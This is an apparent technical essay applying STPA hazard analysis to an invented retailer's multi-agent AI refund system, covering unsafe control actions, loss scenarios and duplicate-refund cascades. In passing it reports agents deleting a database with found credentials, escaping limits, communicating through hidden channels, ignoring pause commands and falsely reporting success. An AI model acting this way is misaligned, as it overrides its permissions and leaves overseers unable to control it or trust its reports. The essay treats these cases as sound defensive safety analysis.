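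Holthaus describes choosing the right level of abstraction as a major challenge in Google's first workshop, where seven participants spent two days modelling seven different systems. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Participants enjoyed it, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. A retailer without an experienced analyst will probably have to redraw its first diagram several times.

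Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a few broad boxes and dividing them later, for example by treating two or three pilots as one "flight crew". But a broad box can hide a control loop. The box for the refund agent contains a language model and the software around it, which may send each payment instruction several times without the model's involvement. An analyst who never divides this box could miss those retries.

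*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) offers a precedent for dividing an AI tool in the control structure. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and treats the model, the checks on its output and the on-call engineer as separate controllers. The hazards it identifies include a model call that is never logged and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Both would have been easy to miss if the whole tool had been drawn as a single box.

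### Tools chosen while the agent is running

A control structure has a fixed set of arrows, but an agent may be able to find and use a new tool during a task. Even familiar tools can be dangerous in combination. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that can list events and send emails, each harmless on its own. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's coworkers why in an email.

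Doshi and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, in which tool descriptions are minimal and optional. Their proposal would require every tool to carry labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. Software outside the agent would then check each call against rules that block it, allow it, or require a further step or a person's confirmation. An analyst could draw one arrow for a class of tools, such as those that send information outside the company, and write rules for that class.

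Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program found leaks only when the rules were absent. They had not yet built the checking software for real tools. The labels also have to be correct, so they suggest that companies restrict agents to trusted vendors or require certification.

*Soteria* (2026) takes a related approach, giving each tool a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. It also uses specifications that apply to the complete sequence of calls. The retailer could use a precondition to reject a negative refund. A rule against paying twice for the same return would need a specification, because it depends on earlier calls.

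Neither approach redraws the control structure when an agent gains a new power. The closest precedent is *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which applies STPA to software that adjusts itself while running.

### Agents that both control and are controlled

The coordinator agent takes orders from the supervisor and gives orders to three other agents. Standard STPA can represent this dual role. Leveson and Thomas treat an aircraft's automation as something that both controls the aircraft and is controlled by the crew, and Carlucci and colleagues do the same with their coding agent.

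*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts to help analysts think of reasons an agent might disobey. In one entry, an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended and complies with a command only when the command doesn't interfere with its own goals. An agent in the middle of the hierarchy also writes the reports that its superiors rely on. The retailer can reduce this dependence by sending the supervisor information directly from the payment service, since feedback in a control structure may skip levels.

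### Agents without a hierarchy

The refund, stock and message agents have no authority over one another. Leveson and Thomas draw horizontal arrows between such peers to show information that is neither a command nor feedback. This notation works while the coordinator agent is in charge. If the retailer removed the coordinator and let the other three pass tasks among themselves, no controller would be responsible for the return as a whole. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or without a single controller.

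*Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) sets out a framework for describing how controllers work together. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, develops the framework into STPA-Teaming, a method that extends STPA to teams. The analyst looks for unsafe combinations of commands that arise from gaps, overlaps, transfers or mismatches in authority. Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

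Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe another extension, STPA-Coordination, in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies it to missions with several drones, where observers had seen poor communication, unclear roles and mismatched intent between operators and drones. A retailer could look for the same problems among its agents, but evidence from aircraft and drones does not show how well either extension works for language models.

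### Two controllers acting on one record

Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process, each may assume that the other has dealt with a problem. The returns service has more controllers than its diagram suggests. If 167 requests arrive each hour and each takes six minutes, about 17 are in progress at any moment:

requests in progress = requests per hour × hours per request = 167 × 0.1 ≈ 17

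One box in the diagram may therefore represent several running copies of the refund agent. Suppose a customer asks for the same $60 refund on the website and by email. Two copies of the agent read the customer record, both see that no refund has been paid, and both issue one. Either refund alone would have been correct. The analyst can expose this problem by drawing two refund agents.

Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming is a method for analysing such overlaps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten control actions form 45 pairs. If each action can be either given or withheld, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, without counting differences in timing. The method uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and automates part of the work. For a first analysis, the retailer could examine only the pairs that affect the same return and can cost money.

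### Channels that the diagram omits

Agents may influence each other through channels that the control structure doesn't show. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. In the returns service, one agent could leave a remark in the customer record's free-text notes field, and another could take it as an instruction. A customer might also quote the message agent's email in a new request, and the coordinator agent would then read the quoted text as new evidence.

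An analyst can search for such channels by listing every place where one agent can write and another can read. None of the extensions to STPA described above ensures that the list is complete, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. The retailer could limit the damage by setting the checking software proposed by Doshi and colleagues to refuse any call that no rule covers. But this would work only for calls that pass through the software, and agents could still exchange information through permitted calls, such as updates to the customer record.

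## Listing the unsafe control actions

In the third step of STPA, the analysts take each command in the control structure and work out when it would create a hazard. The invented returns service has ten commands, from "delegate refund" to "pause deployment". In the fourth step, the analysts work out why an agent might give a bad command.

### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* illustrates the four types with the controller of an aircraft's automatic brakes:

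1. Not given: the controller doesn't brake after landing.
2. Given: it brakes during a normal takeoff.
3. Given too early, too late or in the wrong order: it starts braking too late after touchdown.
4. Stopped too soon or continued too long: it stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

Ten commands and four types of unsafe control action make a grid of 40 cells. The fourth type applies only to commands with a duration, and nine of the retailer's commands have none, so 31 cells remain. The exception is "pause deployment", because the supervisor could leave the agents paused until refunds are overdue. An analyst could instead treat the pause as momentary and ask whether the supervisor might give a separate "resume deployment" command too late. The retailer's list has no such command, so filling in the grid has revealed an omission in the control structure.

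Other software commands can have a duration. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) analyses an on-call engineer's command to roll a service back to its previous version. The rollback reaches 1% of the service first, then 10%, then all of it. If the engineer stops it too soon, part of the service keeps running the faulty version.

A cell can hold several entries or none. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider too much, too little and the wrong direction when a command includes a quantity. For a refund, that means overpaying, underpaying and paying the wrong person.

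Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The types do seem to cover every case, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. A team's list of unsafe control actions can still be incomplete. The team could fill in all 31 cells and miss the double refund if nobody thought of a customer who already had the money.

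### Thomas's formal definition

John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, had earlier worked out a way to search for such situations systematically. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, defines an unsafe control action as a combination of four elements:

(S, T, CA, C)

For the double refund, they are:

- S, the controller: the refund agent
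- T, the type: provided
- CA, the control action: issue refund
- C, the context: the payment service has already paid for this return

In this definition, T has only two values, "provided" and "not provided". Thomas then checks timing by asking whether a command that is safe in a given context would become hazardous if it were given too early or too late.

A combination counts as unsafe only if it causes one of the hazards from the first step, in this case H-1, an overpayment. An analyst who finds a worrying combination that causes none of them should check whether the list of hazards is too short. In the rollback exercise, for example, Thomas and colleagues consider an engineer who rolls back a version that isn't harming customers. None of their four hazards covers this, so they suggest a fifth, in which the company can't keep up its release schedule.

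A context consists of one or more conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as "payment: complete". Thomas takes the variables from the hazards. For example, H-1 depends on what the retailer has paid and what it owes. The refund agent's process model must include the same variables, or the agent can't distinguish a safe refund from an unsafe one.

### Thirty-six contexts for one command

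Suppose the retailer owes a refund once it has received and accepted the returned item. For "issue refund", the analysts choose three variables:

- Payment: not started, in progress or complete
- Item: not received, accepted or rejected
- Approval: not needed, pending, granted or refused

The number of contexts is the product of the numbers of values:

contexts = 3 × 3 × 4 = 36

rows = 36 contexts × 4 types = 144

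If the other nine commands needed as many rows, the whole analysis would have 1,440. Each added variable multiplies the number of rows. If the analysts added the refund amount, with the values too low, correct and too high, "issue refund" alone would need 432 rows.

A refund has no duration, so the fourth type does not apply and 108 rows remain. Most of these need no separate analysis because a single rule can cover many contexts. For example, if a payment has already started, another refund is unsafe whatever the state of the item or the approval. That rule covers 24 of the 36 contexts. Thomas writes "doesn't matter" in columns that don't affect whether the action is unsafe, and the same approach reduces the refund table to five rows.

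| Payment | Item | Approval | Contexts | Agent issues the refund | Agent withholds the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In progress or complete | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 24 | Unsafe (H-1) | Safe |
| Not started | Not received or rejected | Doesn't matter | 8 | Unsafe (H-1) | Safe |
| Not started | Accepted | Refused | 1 | Unsafe (H-1) | Safe |
| Not started | Accepted | Pending | 1 | Unsafe (H-1) | Unsafe once the promised date passes (H-2) |
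| Not started | Accepted | Not needed or granted | 2 | Safe if the amount and the customer are right | Unsafe (H-2) |

Issuing a refund is safe in only two of the 36 contexts, but nearly all ordinary returns should reach one of those two before the agent pays.

Timing adds only one entry, a refund that the agent issues "too late", after the promised date. A refund is "too early" if the agent issues it before the retailer has accepted the item, which the second row already covers. Thomas notes a similar overlap for train doors, since opening them "before the train has stopped" is the same as opening them while the train is moving.

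The row for pending approval contains a conflict. If the promised date arrives before the supervisor decides, the refund agent risks overpaying by issuing the refund and leaves the customer waiting by withholding it. Thomas includes a formal check for contexts like this, where both giving and withholding a command are hazardous. His example is a fire on a moving train, when opening the doors and keeping them shut are both dangerous. Software can detect such a conflict but can't resolve it, and no instruction to the refund agent would resolve this one. The retailer has to change something else, for example by giving the supervisor a deadline or promising customers a later date.

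Analysts can also shrink a table through abstraction, which means merging values that call for the same decision. The train-door table in the *STPA Primer* has a single "emergency" column for fire, smoke, toxic gas and anything else that requires an evacuation. The retailer could reduce its three variables to yes-or-no questions: has a payment started, has the retailer accepted the item, and has the refund been cleared? That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. But "not cleared" combines refused refunds with pending ones, so the conflict over the promised date disappears from the table. An analyst should merge two values only after checking that they lead to the same answer both for giving the command and for withholding it.

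Thomas shows that software can generate the full list of combinations, so engineers only need to remove the harmless ones. This works only if the analysts have chosen the right variables and values. Suppose a customer returns two $60 pairs of shoes and the refund agent pays for one. The refund is now partly paid, which fits neither "not started" nor "complete", and an analyst who files it under "complete" will forbid the agent from paying the other $60. Adding a fourth value, "part paid", would fix this and raise the number of contexts to 48, but engineers would not discover the need for it by removing rows.

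Better automation does not remove this limit. *FASR* (2026) presents a tool that identifies unsafe control actions from a formal model of the system, and demonstrates it on an aircraft brake controller. It offers "complete identification", but the list is complete only relative to the model. If the retailer's model had no "part paid" state, the tool's list would omit the unsafe control actions that depend on that state.

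### Writing the entries

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts, Thomas's four plus the link to a hazard. The table has eight entries for the returns service.

| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Gives | Issue refund | when the payment service has already paid for that return | H-1 |
| Refund agent | Gives, with too high an amount | Issue refund | when the retailer has accepted only some of the items on the order | H-1 |
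| Refund agent | Does not give | Issue refund | when the retailer has accepted the item, no payment has started, and approval is granted or not needed | H-2 |
| Stock agent | Gives too early | Adjust stock | before staff have inspected an item that the command puts on sale | H-4 |
| Stock agent | Gives | Place purchase order | when enough of the same goods are already on their way | H-4 |
| Message agent | Gives | Send email | when the email contains a customer's private information and the address belongs to someone else | H-3 |
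| Supervisor | Gives too late | Pause deployment | more than a set number of minutes after duplicate refunds begin | H-1 |
| Supervisor | Continues too long | Pause deployment | after staff have fixed the fault and while refunds are falling due | H-2 |

The entry for the late pause needs a numerical time limit, which the retailer can take from its time budget. Without one, nobody could test whether a pause came in time.

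When the supervisor considers a pause, the retailer may already be in a hazardous state. The *STPA Primer* warns against marking every command in such a context as unsafe. The analyst should ask whether the command would keep the system in that state or help it recover. Once duplicate refunds have begun, a pause would help the retailer recover, so withholding it is unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts commonly make two mistakes when writing entries. They give the outcome instead of the context, or they describe the context as what the controller believes instead of what is true.

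| Badly formed entry | What is wrong | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves a refund, and the retailer loses money. | It gives the result but not the situation that makes approval unsafe. | The supervisor approves a refund when the amount is more than the retailer owes. (H-1) |
| The stock agent places a purchase order when it wrongly believes that the warehouse is empty. | It describes a belief, which is only one possible cause. | The stock agent places a purchase order when the warehouse already holds enough of the item. (H-4) |

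Without a context, the first entry could only become the rule "the supervisor must not approve refunds". The analyst can invert the corrected version into a usable constraint, "the supervisor must not approve a refund for more than the retailer owes". The second mistake narrows the search for causes too soon, since the stock agent might know that the warehouse is full and still place an order because the coordinator agent told it to.

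An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. Leveson and Thomas would still list an aircraft's automatic system failing to brake, even though the crew can brake by hand, because STPA assumes the worst case. Likewise, the double refund would stay on the retailer's list even if the payment service promises to reject repeated instructions. 向山 (2025), in a Japanese guide to this step, allows analysts to drop an entry that is logically possible but plainly could never happen, provided they record why. This is compatible with the worst-case rule as long as analysts don't drop an entry just because a safeguard should stop it.

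Much of this work is clerical, so software can do some of it. In the tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ordinary code creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and a language model only fills in the slots.

### Commands that are unsafe only together

The first entry in the retailer's list covers the start of the double-refund cascade, whatever sets it off. The rest of the cascade is harder to find. The shoes left on hold would be listed under the stock agent and the misleading email under the message agent, with nothing to connect the two entries. The refund agent's misleading line in the customer record would not appear, because it is feedback in the control structure, not a command.

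Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, argue that examining one command at a time is a basic weakness of STPA, because dangerous combinations of commands and cascading failures are then "impossible" to find. They still found the method useful when they applied it to a quarry where a control system directs a fleet of driverless haulers and a person can take over any one of them by remote control. Their first brainstorming session produced 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the control system releases a hauler when it shouldn't, and the machine may then keep moving with nobody in control.

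The returns service has a combination of this kind. Suppose a customer sends back a $60 pair of shoes, then changes their mind and asks for the same pair back. The refund agent cancels the refund before the money leaves, but the stock agent is still working on the original request and lists the shoes for sale.

| | Refund goes ahead | Refund agent cancels the refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Stock agent puts the shoes on sale** | An ordinary return | Once the shoes sell, the customer has neither the money nor the shoes (H-2) |
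| **Stock agent keeps the shoes on hold** | The customer has the money, and the retailer can sell the shoes later | The retailer can send the shoes back |

Each agent has responded correctly to one of the customer's requests, and each command would be harmless without the other.

"Impossible" is still too strong. Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include earlier commands and the states of other controllers, so an analyst could write "the refund agent cancels a refund when the item is already back on sale". But the analyst would have to think to add "back on sale" to the item's possible states, which was not needed in the table for "issue refund". The two agents might also act within the same second. The shoes would not yet be on sale when the refund agent checked, and the refund would still be active when the stock agent checked, so both agents would be acting in safe contexts.

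### Conflicts, gaps and order

An analyst could list combinations of commands directly. Each command in a pair can be given or withheld, so the 45 possible pairs make 180 combinations. If each combination needed 36 contexts, the table would have 6,480 rows and still not cover timing. The extensions of STPA for several controllers therefore try to direct the analyst to the combinations most likely to matter.

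*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* starts from the finished list of unsafe control actions and helps the analyst find possible conflicts between controllers. The method is meant for systems that combine controllers from teams that may never have coordinated their designs. A company builds such a system when it buys its refund agent and its stock agent from different suppliers. The retailer could take each context in its list and ask whether another agent's ordinary work might create it. The stock agent, for example, could create the context "when the item is already back on sale".

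*Gaps in responsibility.* Unlike a conflict between two commands, a gap can arise when nobody gives a command. After the refund agent cancels a refund, someone must tell the stock agent to keep the shoes. The coordinator agent could do it, but only if its instructions cover cancellations. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, argued that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on coordination between interdependent decision-makers, and extended STAMP to provide it. In STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin first adds nine kinds of collaboration to the control structure so that the analyst has to consider them. The method also covers transfers of authority. In the returns service, authority over a refund passes from the refund agent to the supervisor and back whenever the amount exceeds $200. If the refund agent treats its request for approval as the end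 of the task, it may never act on the supervisor's approval.

An ordinary return requires a refund, a stock change and an email, which can happen in six different sequences. If the refund has to come first, so that the email is true and the retailer doesn't resell shoes it has yet to refund, four of the six are wrong. STPA's third type of unsafe control action includes commands in the wrong order, but here each command goes to a different service, and no service receives enough information to detect the mistake.

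Doshi and colleagues write an ordering rule that requires their calendar agent to email every attendee immediately after each change to an event. The retailer could use a similar rule, requiring the payment service to confirm a refund before the stock agent puts the item on sale. If nobody can cancel a confirmed refund, this rule also prevents the dangerous pair. However, a lost confirmation would leave good shoes on hold.

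Baumgart and Punnekkat propose a further extension that tracks the states of the machines using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between states as events occur. They use the nets to check whether parts of a system can end up with conflicting information about its overall state. They also want analysts to look for deadlocks, in which every message is correct but each part is waiting for another, and to check that the system can always reach a safe state. The retailer's engineers could build a net from the possible states of the refund and the shoes, then search it for any route to "refund cancelled, shoes on sale". This would find the dangerous pair regardless of which command came first, as long as the engineers had included both states.

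### Commands that no list contains

All these methods start from known commands, but an agent can write code, discover an undocumented interface or, like the one at PocketOS, use credentials it finds in a file. An analyst who listed only the commands needed for the PocketOS agent's task would have had no cell for "delete database".

One reply is that permissions can limit the list. *SPA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model must submit a plan for checking before acting. A simple interpreter then carries out the approved plan exactly. Tools can run in sealed containers with no network access, and any untrusted text, such as a customer's email, goes to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. If the retailer's agents worked this way, the analysts could take their list of commands from the interpreter's list of tools, and adding a command would require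 a deliberate change. However, an agent that must follow its plan exactly can't improvise when something unexpected happens during a return.

The limit is more useful when the tools are narrow. An analyst can examine a command like "Issue a refund on this return", but "Run any command on the payment database" covers thousands of possible actions in one row of the grid. Doshi and colleagues focus on single-task agents for a similar reason, since it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. A permitted command can also carry a harmful value. In *SPA*, the separate model's answer must have the right format, but a customer's email could still influence its content, so a wrong amount might reach the refund command. The analysts therefore still need the context table.

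Agents can also get past such limits, as they did in the 2026 breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The retailer's analysts can't list every command that an agent might gain this way, but they can examine how the supervisor could respond. At present, its only response is "pause deployment", which goes to the agents themselves. An agent that has escaped its limits might ignore this command, so the supervisor also needs one that goes directly to the payment service and cancels the agents' access.

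## Tracing what would cause each unsafe action

The retailer now knows when each command would be dangerous, but not why an agent would give it at the wrong moment. In the fourth step of STPA, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain what leads to an unsafe control action or a hazard.

The *STPA Handbook* warns that the most common mistake at this stage is to list single factors rather than full scenarios. For the double refund, such a list would include the lost reply, which the retailer can't fully prevent, but omit the refund agent's reaction to it, which the retailer can change.

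### Four classes of loss scenario

In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sorts scenarios into four classes by where the control loop goes wrong. The classes were already in the handbook, but Thomas gives each one a fixed wording so that analysts can write a broad version of every scenario before looking for detailed causes. The table applies the classes to one entry on the retailer's list, in which the refund agent issues a refund for a return that the payment service has already paid.

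| Class | What goes wrong | Broad scenario for the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The controller decides wrongly despite correct information. | A reply confirms the payment, and the refund agent pays again anyway. |
| Feedback | The controller's information is wrong, late or missing. | The customer has the money, but nothing the refund agent receives shows it. |
| Delivery | The command does not arrive as the controller sent it. | The refund agent sends one instruction, and the payment service receives two. |
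| Process | The controlled process behaves wrongly. | The payment service receives one instruction and pays twice. |

In the delivery and process scenarios, the refund agent does nothing wrong but the customer still receives $120, so an analyst who studied only the agent would miss both scenarios.

Thomas's main example is a feedback scenario, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the footpads detected the vibration and signalled a touchdown. The computer shut down the engines in mid-air, and the lander hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour. The sensors and the computer both met their specifications.

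In every class, Thomas asks analysts to look for causes that involve no failure as well as those that do. For the lander, the analyst assumes that the sensor works and asks what would make it report a touchdown while the lander is still in the air. Enough vibration would do so, and engineers who know the spacecraft can then list what might shake it. By asking the same question about the returns service, the analyst finds the reply that arrives just after the refund agent stops waiting.

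The wording is reversed when the danger comes from a failure to give a command. In the exercise by Thomas and colleagues, an on-call engineer fails to roll back a version that is harming customers. In a delivery scenario, the engineer orders the rollback but a freeze on all changes blocks it. In a process scenario, the order arrives but the service rejects it because someone has made an emergency repair by hand and the service is designed not to overwrite such repairs.

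### Language models in the four classes

Thomas suggests looking for decision scenarios in a controller's responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode and other inputs. Suppose the refund agent has received confirmation of a payment but pays again. It may have misread its instruction to "make sure the customer is refunded" as an order to pay. It may have interpreted "refund accepted" as "request accepted for review". Or the customer may have emailed to say that no money has arrived, a misleading input that conflicts with the correct confirmation.

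Feedback scenarios often involve stale context, because information the agent read earlier stays in its process model after the facts have changed. Software between the service and the model can also corrupt accurate feedback. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 18 faults in how tool responses are handled on their way back to the application that runs the model.

The same catalogue lists 19 faults in which a tool existed in the code but was missing, duplicated or unusable in practice. These can cause delivery scenarios, because an agent can't stop a payment if it can't reach the "cancel refund" tool.

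In a process scenario, a tool may not do what its description says. Unlike an engineer, who can check the code, an agent usually has only the description. If a "cancel refund" tool only closes the customer's case, the agent will assume the payment has been stopped when the money is still going out. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines such mismatches in real tools and argues that developers should have to show that a tool's description matches its code before publishing it.

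The classes matter because a better model prevents some scenarios much more reliably than others. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services, made commands fail in various ways, and compared the results with a ledger of what had happened. Li doesn't use STPA, but the faults fit its classes.

| Fault | Class | Episodes in which frontier models duplicated an action |
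|---|---|---|
| The command worked, but the reply was lost | Feedback | 0.5% |
| The command was still in progress when the agent checked | Feedback | 56% |
| The network delivered the command twice | Delivery | 74% |

These models had instructions to perform every action exactly once. After a lost reply, they nearly always checked whether the action had gone through before retrying, while weaker models duplicated it in 18% of episodes. When the network delivered a command twice, the agent had sent it once and received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check. Unlike the retailer's billing service, Li's simulated one ignores repeated refunds, so the duplicates were of other actions, such as charges and emails.

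Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a command in progress. Suppose the refund agent gets no reply and finds no refund in the list of payments. Its command may have been lost or may still be on its way, and the list looks the same in both cases. If the command was lost, the agent can complete the refund only by eventually sending it again. But if the agent resends after ten minutes and the original goes through after eleven, the customer gets two payments. In general, if the agent retries within time T and the list of payments lags by λ, any original that takes longer than T + λ causes a duplicate. Checking is enough only if there is a known limit on how long a command can take and the agent waits that long.

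An agent can also ask a person or report that it is unsure, so a newer model may still do better. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) quotes Li's results for two OpenAI models when a command was still in progress. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action 65% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 25% of the time.

### Google's quota incident of 2021

Falzone and Sloss describe a Google outage that contained two feedback scenarios, one inside the other. Google sets quotas on the computing resources that some of its internal services may use. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each of these services and lowers its quota if the service consistently uses less. Lowering a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action.

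The rightsizer gets its usage figures through a complicated calculation on data from several collectors. In 2021 the figures for a critical service were wrong, and the rightsizer calculated a quota far below what the service was really using. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. When the hold ended, the new quota took effect and a significant outage followed.

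The rightsizer worked as designed but acted on false information. The engineers who could have cancelled the change had no information, and their unsafe control action was to leave the pending reduction in place when the service needed the resources. The account involves no delivery or process scenarios, because the quota system received the reduction and applied it.

This hold, like the retailer's proposed hold on refunds, could help only if someone could see what was being held. The first visible sign of trouble was the outage, so a hold of several weeks gave the engineers no more time to act than one of several seconds.

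Falzone and Sloss say that engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rightsizer's algorithm but understood its feedback less well. They apply the four classes to an incident whose cause they already knew, so the example doesn't show that an analyst would have found the fault beforehand.

An outage that took down Gmail and YouTube in December 2020 had a similar cause. According to *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (Bergen and Grant, 2020), Google had begun moving its user identification tools to a new storage system in October and misreported some data in the process. A grace period delayed the effect. When it expired, automated systems cut the User ID service's quota (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Google's safety checks against unintended quota changes did not cover a service that reported zero load. Engineers restored most services within minutes by turning off the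 quota system, first in one data centre and then everywhere, according to IT World Canada. Falzone and Sloss don't say whether the two outages were related.

An analyst who traces a fault to the feedback should still look for solutions elsewhere in the loop. The false data in 2020 was a feedback problem, but a better check in the quota system could have caught it. Thomas makes the same point about the lander, whose computer could have ignored very brief touchdown signals.

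### The returns cascade, loop by loop

In the first version of the invented cascade, the reply to the second payment arrived and the coordinator agent closed the case. Suppose instead that the payment service's replies keep getting lost for an hour. The refund agent tries each refund twice, and the coordinator agent starts each failed return twice.

A customer returns a $60 pair of shoes. The payment service refunds the $60, but its reply is lost, so the refund agent sends the instruction again and the customer receives $120 in total. When that reply is lost too, the refund agent writes "refund failed" in the customer record. The coordinator agent reads this and restarts the return. The payment service pays twice more, bringing the total to $240, and the message agent emails the customer an apology for the delay.

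The restart also gives the stock agent a second task for the same return. The stock agent has already put the returned pair on hold until the refund goes through. The inventory service applies holds to a product and not to a particular pair, so the second hold takes a good pair off sale. If the retailer had 40 pairs on sale and 12 customers returned the same shoe during the hour, the count would become:

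pairs on sale = 40 + 12 returned − 12 first holds − 12 second holds = 28

The stock agent reorders from the manufacturer whenever fewer than 30 pairs are on sale, so it places an order even though the warehouse holds 52 pairs.

| Unsafe command | Information behind it | Where the information came from | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent issues the refund again | No reply | The broken connection to the payment service | The customer has $60 |
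| The coordinator agent starts the return again | "Refund failed" | The refund agent's entry in the customer record | The customer has $120 |
| The stock agent puts another pair on hold | A new task for the return | The coordinator agent's restart | The returned pair is already on hold |
| The stock agent orders more shoes | 28 pairs on sale | The stock agent's own repeated holds | The warehouse holds 52 pairs |

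In every row after the first, the false information comes from the controller in the row above. The refund agent's mistaken view of the payment becomes the coordinator agent's feedback, and the coordinator agent's restart becomes the stock agent's instruction. By the last row, the stock agent is responding to a shortage it created.

Each of these four scenarios is minor on its own, and each agent responds sensibly to the information it has, but the damage multiplies when the scenarios are linked. A lost reply alone led to one extra payment, but with the restart the customer receives three. If the same happened to all 167 returns in the hour, the retailer would overpay by about $30,000. Even after the connection is working again, the customer record still shows failed refunds and the manufacturer is still preparing the shoes.

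The false information could also be a report of success. In Li's study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated an action. A coordinator that relied on such reports would close the case, and nobody would look for the missing money.

### Links that STPA requires

In STPA, the analyst has to trace a cascade backwards. The *STPA Handbook* requires any scenario that involves inadequate feedback to explain why the feedback is inadequate. An analyst studying the repeated delegation must therefore ask why the customer record shows a failed refund, which leads back to the refund agent and then to the lost reply.

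Thomas has a similar rule for commands. If a controller acts on an unsafe command, the analyst adds that command to the list from the third step and analyses it in the same way. The retailer's list has no entry for the second stock task, so the analyst would add "the coordinator agent delegates a stock task when the stock agent has already handled that return". Applying both rules lets the analyst trace the wrong purchase order back to the payment service.

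These rules don't require the analyst to trace a cause forwards to its other effects. An analyst who starts with the double refund can stop at the lost reply, which explains it, without asking what else reads the line "refund failed". The team will find the cascade only if it also analyses the purchase order, or later notices that several scenarios share a cause. Even working backwards takes judgement, because Thomas's decision scenarios stop at the edge of the controller and the analyst traces the source of its inputs only "if needed".

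The retailer can add its own forward check. Whenever a scenario puts something false into the customer record, the analysts list every agent that reads the record and ask what each would do next. Three other agents read "Refund failed", so the analysts have three more questions to answer. The check works only for false entries that the analysts have already found.

Tracing can also lead back to where it started. For example, the coordinator agent restarts the return because the refund agent reported a failure, and the refund agent pays again because the coordinator restarted the return. The analyst can stop on reaching a scenario that is already written down, but should note the loop because the damage may grow with each pass.

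### When a scenario is specific enough

A scenario is finished when it is specific enough for engineers to design against. In the *STPA Handbook*'s aircraft example, "the brake controller does not receive the touchdown signal" is too vague. The finished version adds possible reasons, such as wheels that slide on a wet runway and so turn too slowly to register a landing. In the rollback exercise, Thomas and colleagues also add reasons to "feedback does not show the harm to customers". One reason they give is that the monitoring system sends artificial test requests, which may not use the failing part of the service.

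For the returns service, the cause "the refund agent misjudges the payment" identifies nothing an engineer can change. A better version is: "The software connecting the refund agent to the payment service returns the same error when a refund is rejected and when a reply is late, so the agent can't tell them apart." An engineer can give each case its own error, and a tester can reproduce the late reply. Identifying the network equipment that dropped a reply would add little, because any lost reply has the same effect.

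Thomas has analysts look for solutions to the broad scenarios before they refine them, so they can skip the details of any scenario that a simple design change would rule out. Each of the retailer's eight entries produces four broad scenarios, one for each class, which makes 32 in total. On one real project, people who knew the system could explain a broad scenario in less than 15 minutes. At that rate, the retailer's staff would need no more than eight hours to explain all 32.

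### Decision rules that nobody can read

The refund agent's decision to retry depends on its language model's billions of learned numbers as well as on its written instructions. An engineer therefore can't finish a decision scenario by finding the line of code that triggers the retry, as they could with an ordinary program. An analyst can describe a wrong decision without being able to say why the model would make it.

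Liu and colleagues show that written instructions can reveal little about what a model will do. They told models that a request had timed out and that repeating it with the original key was safe. The key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The prompt also showed a second, invalid key. When the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the invalid key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19.

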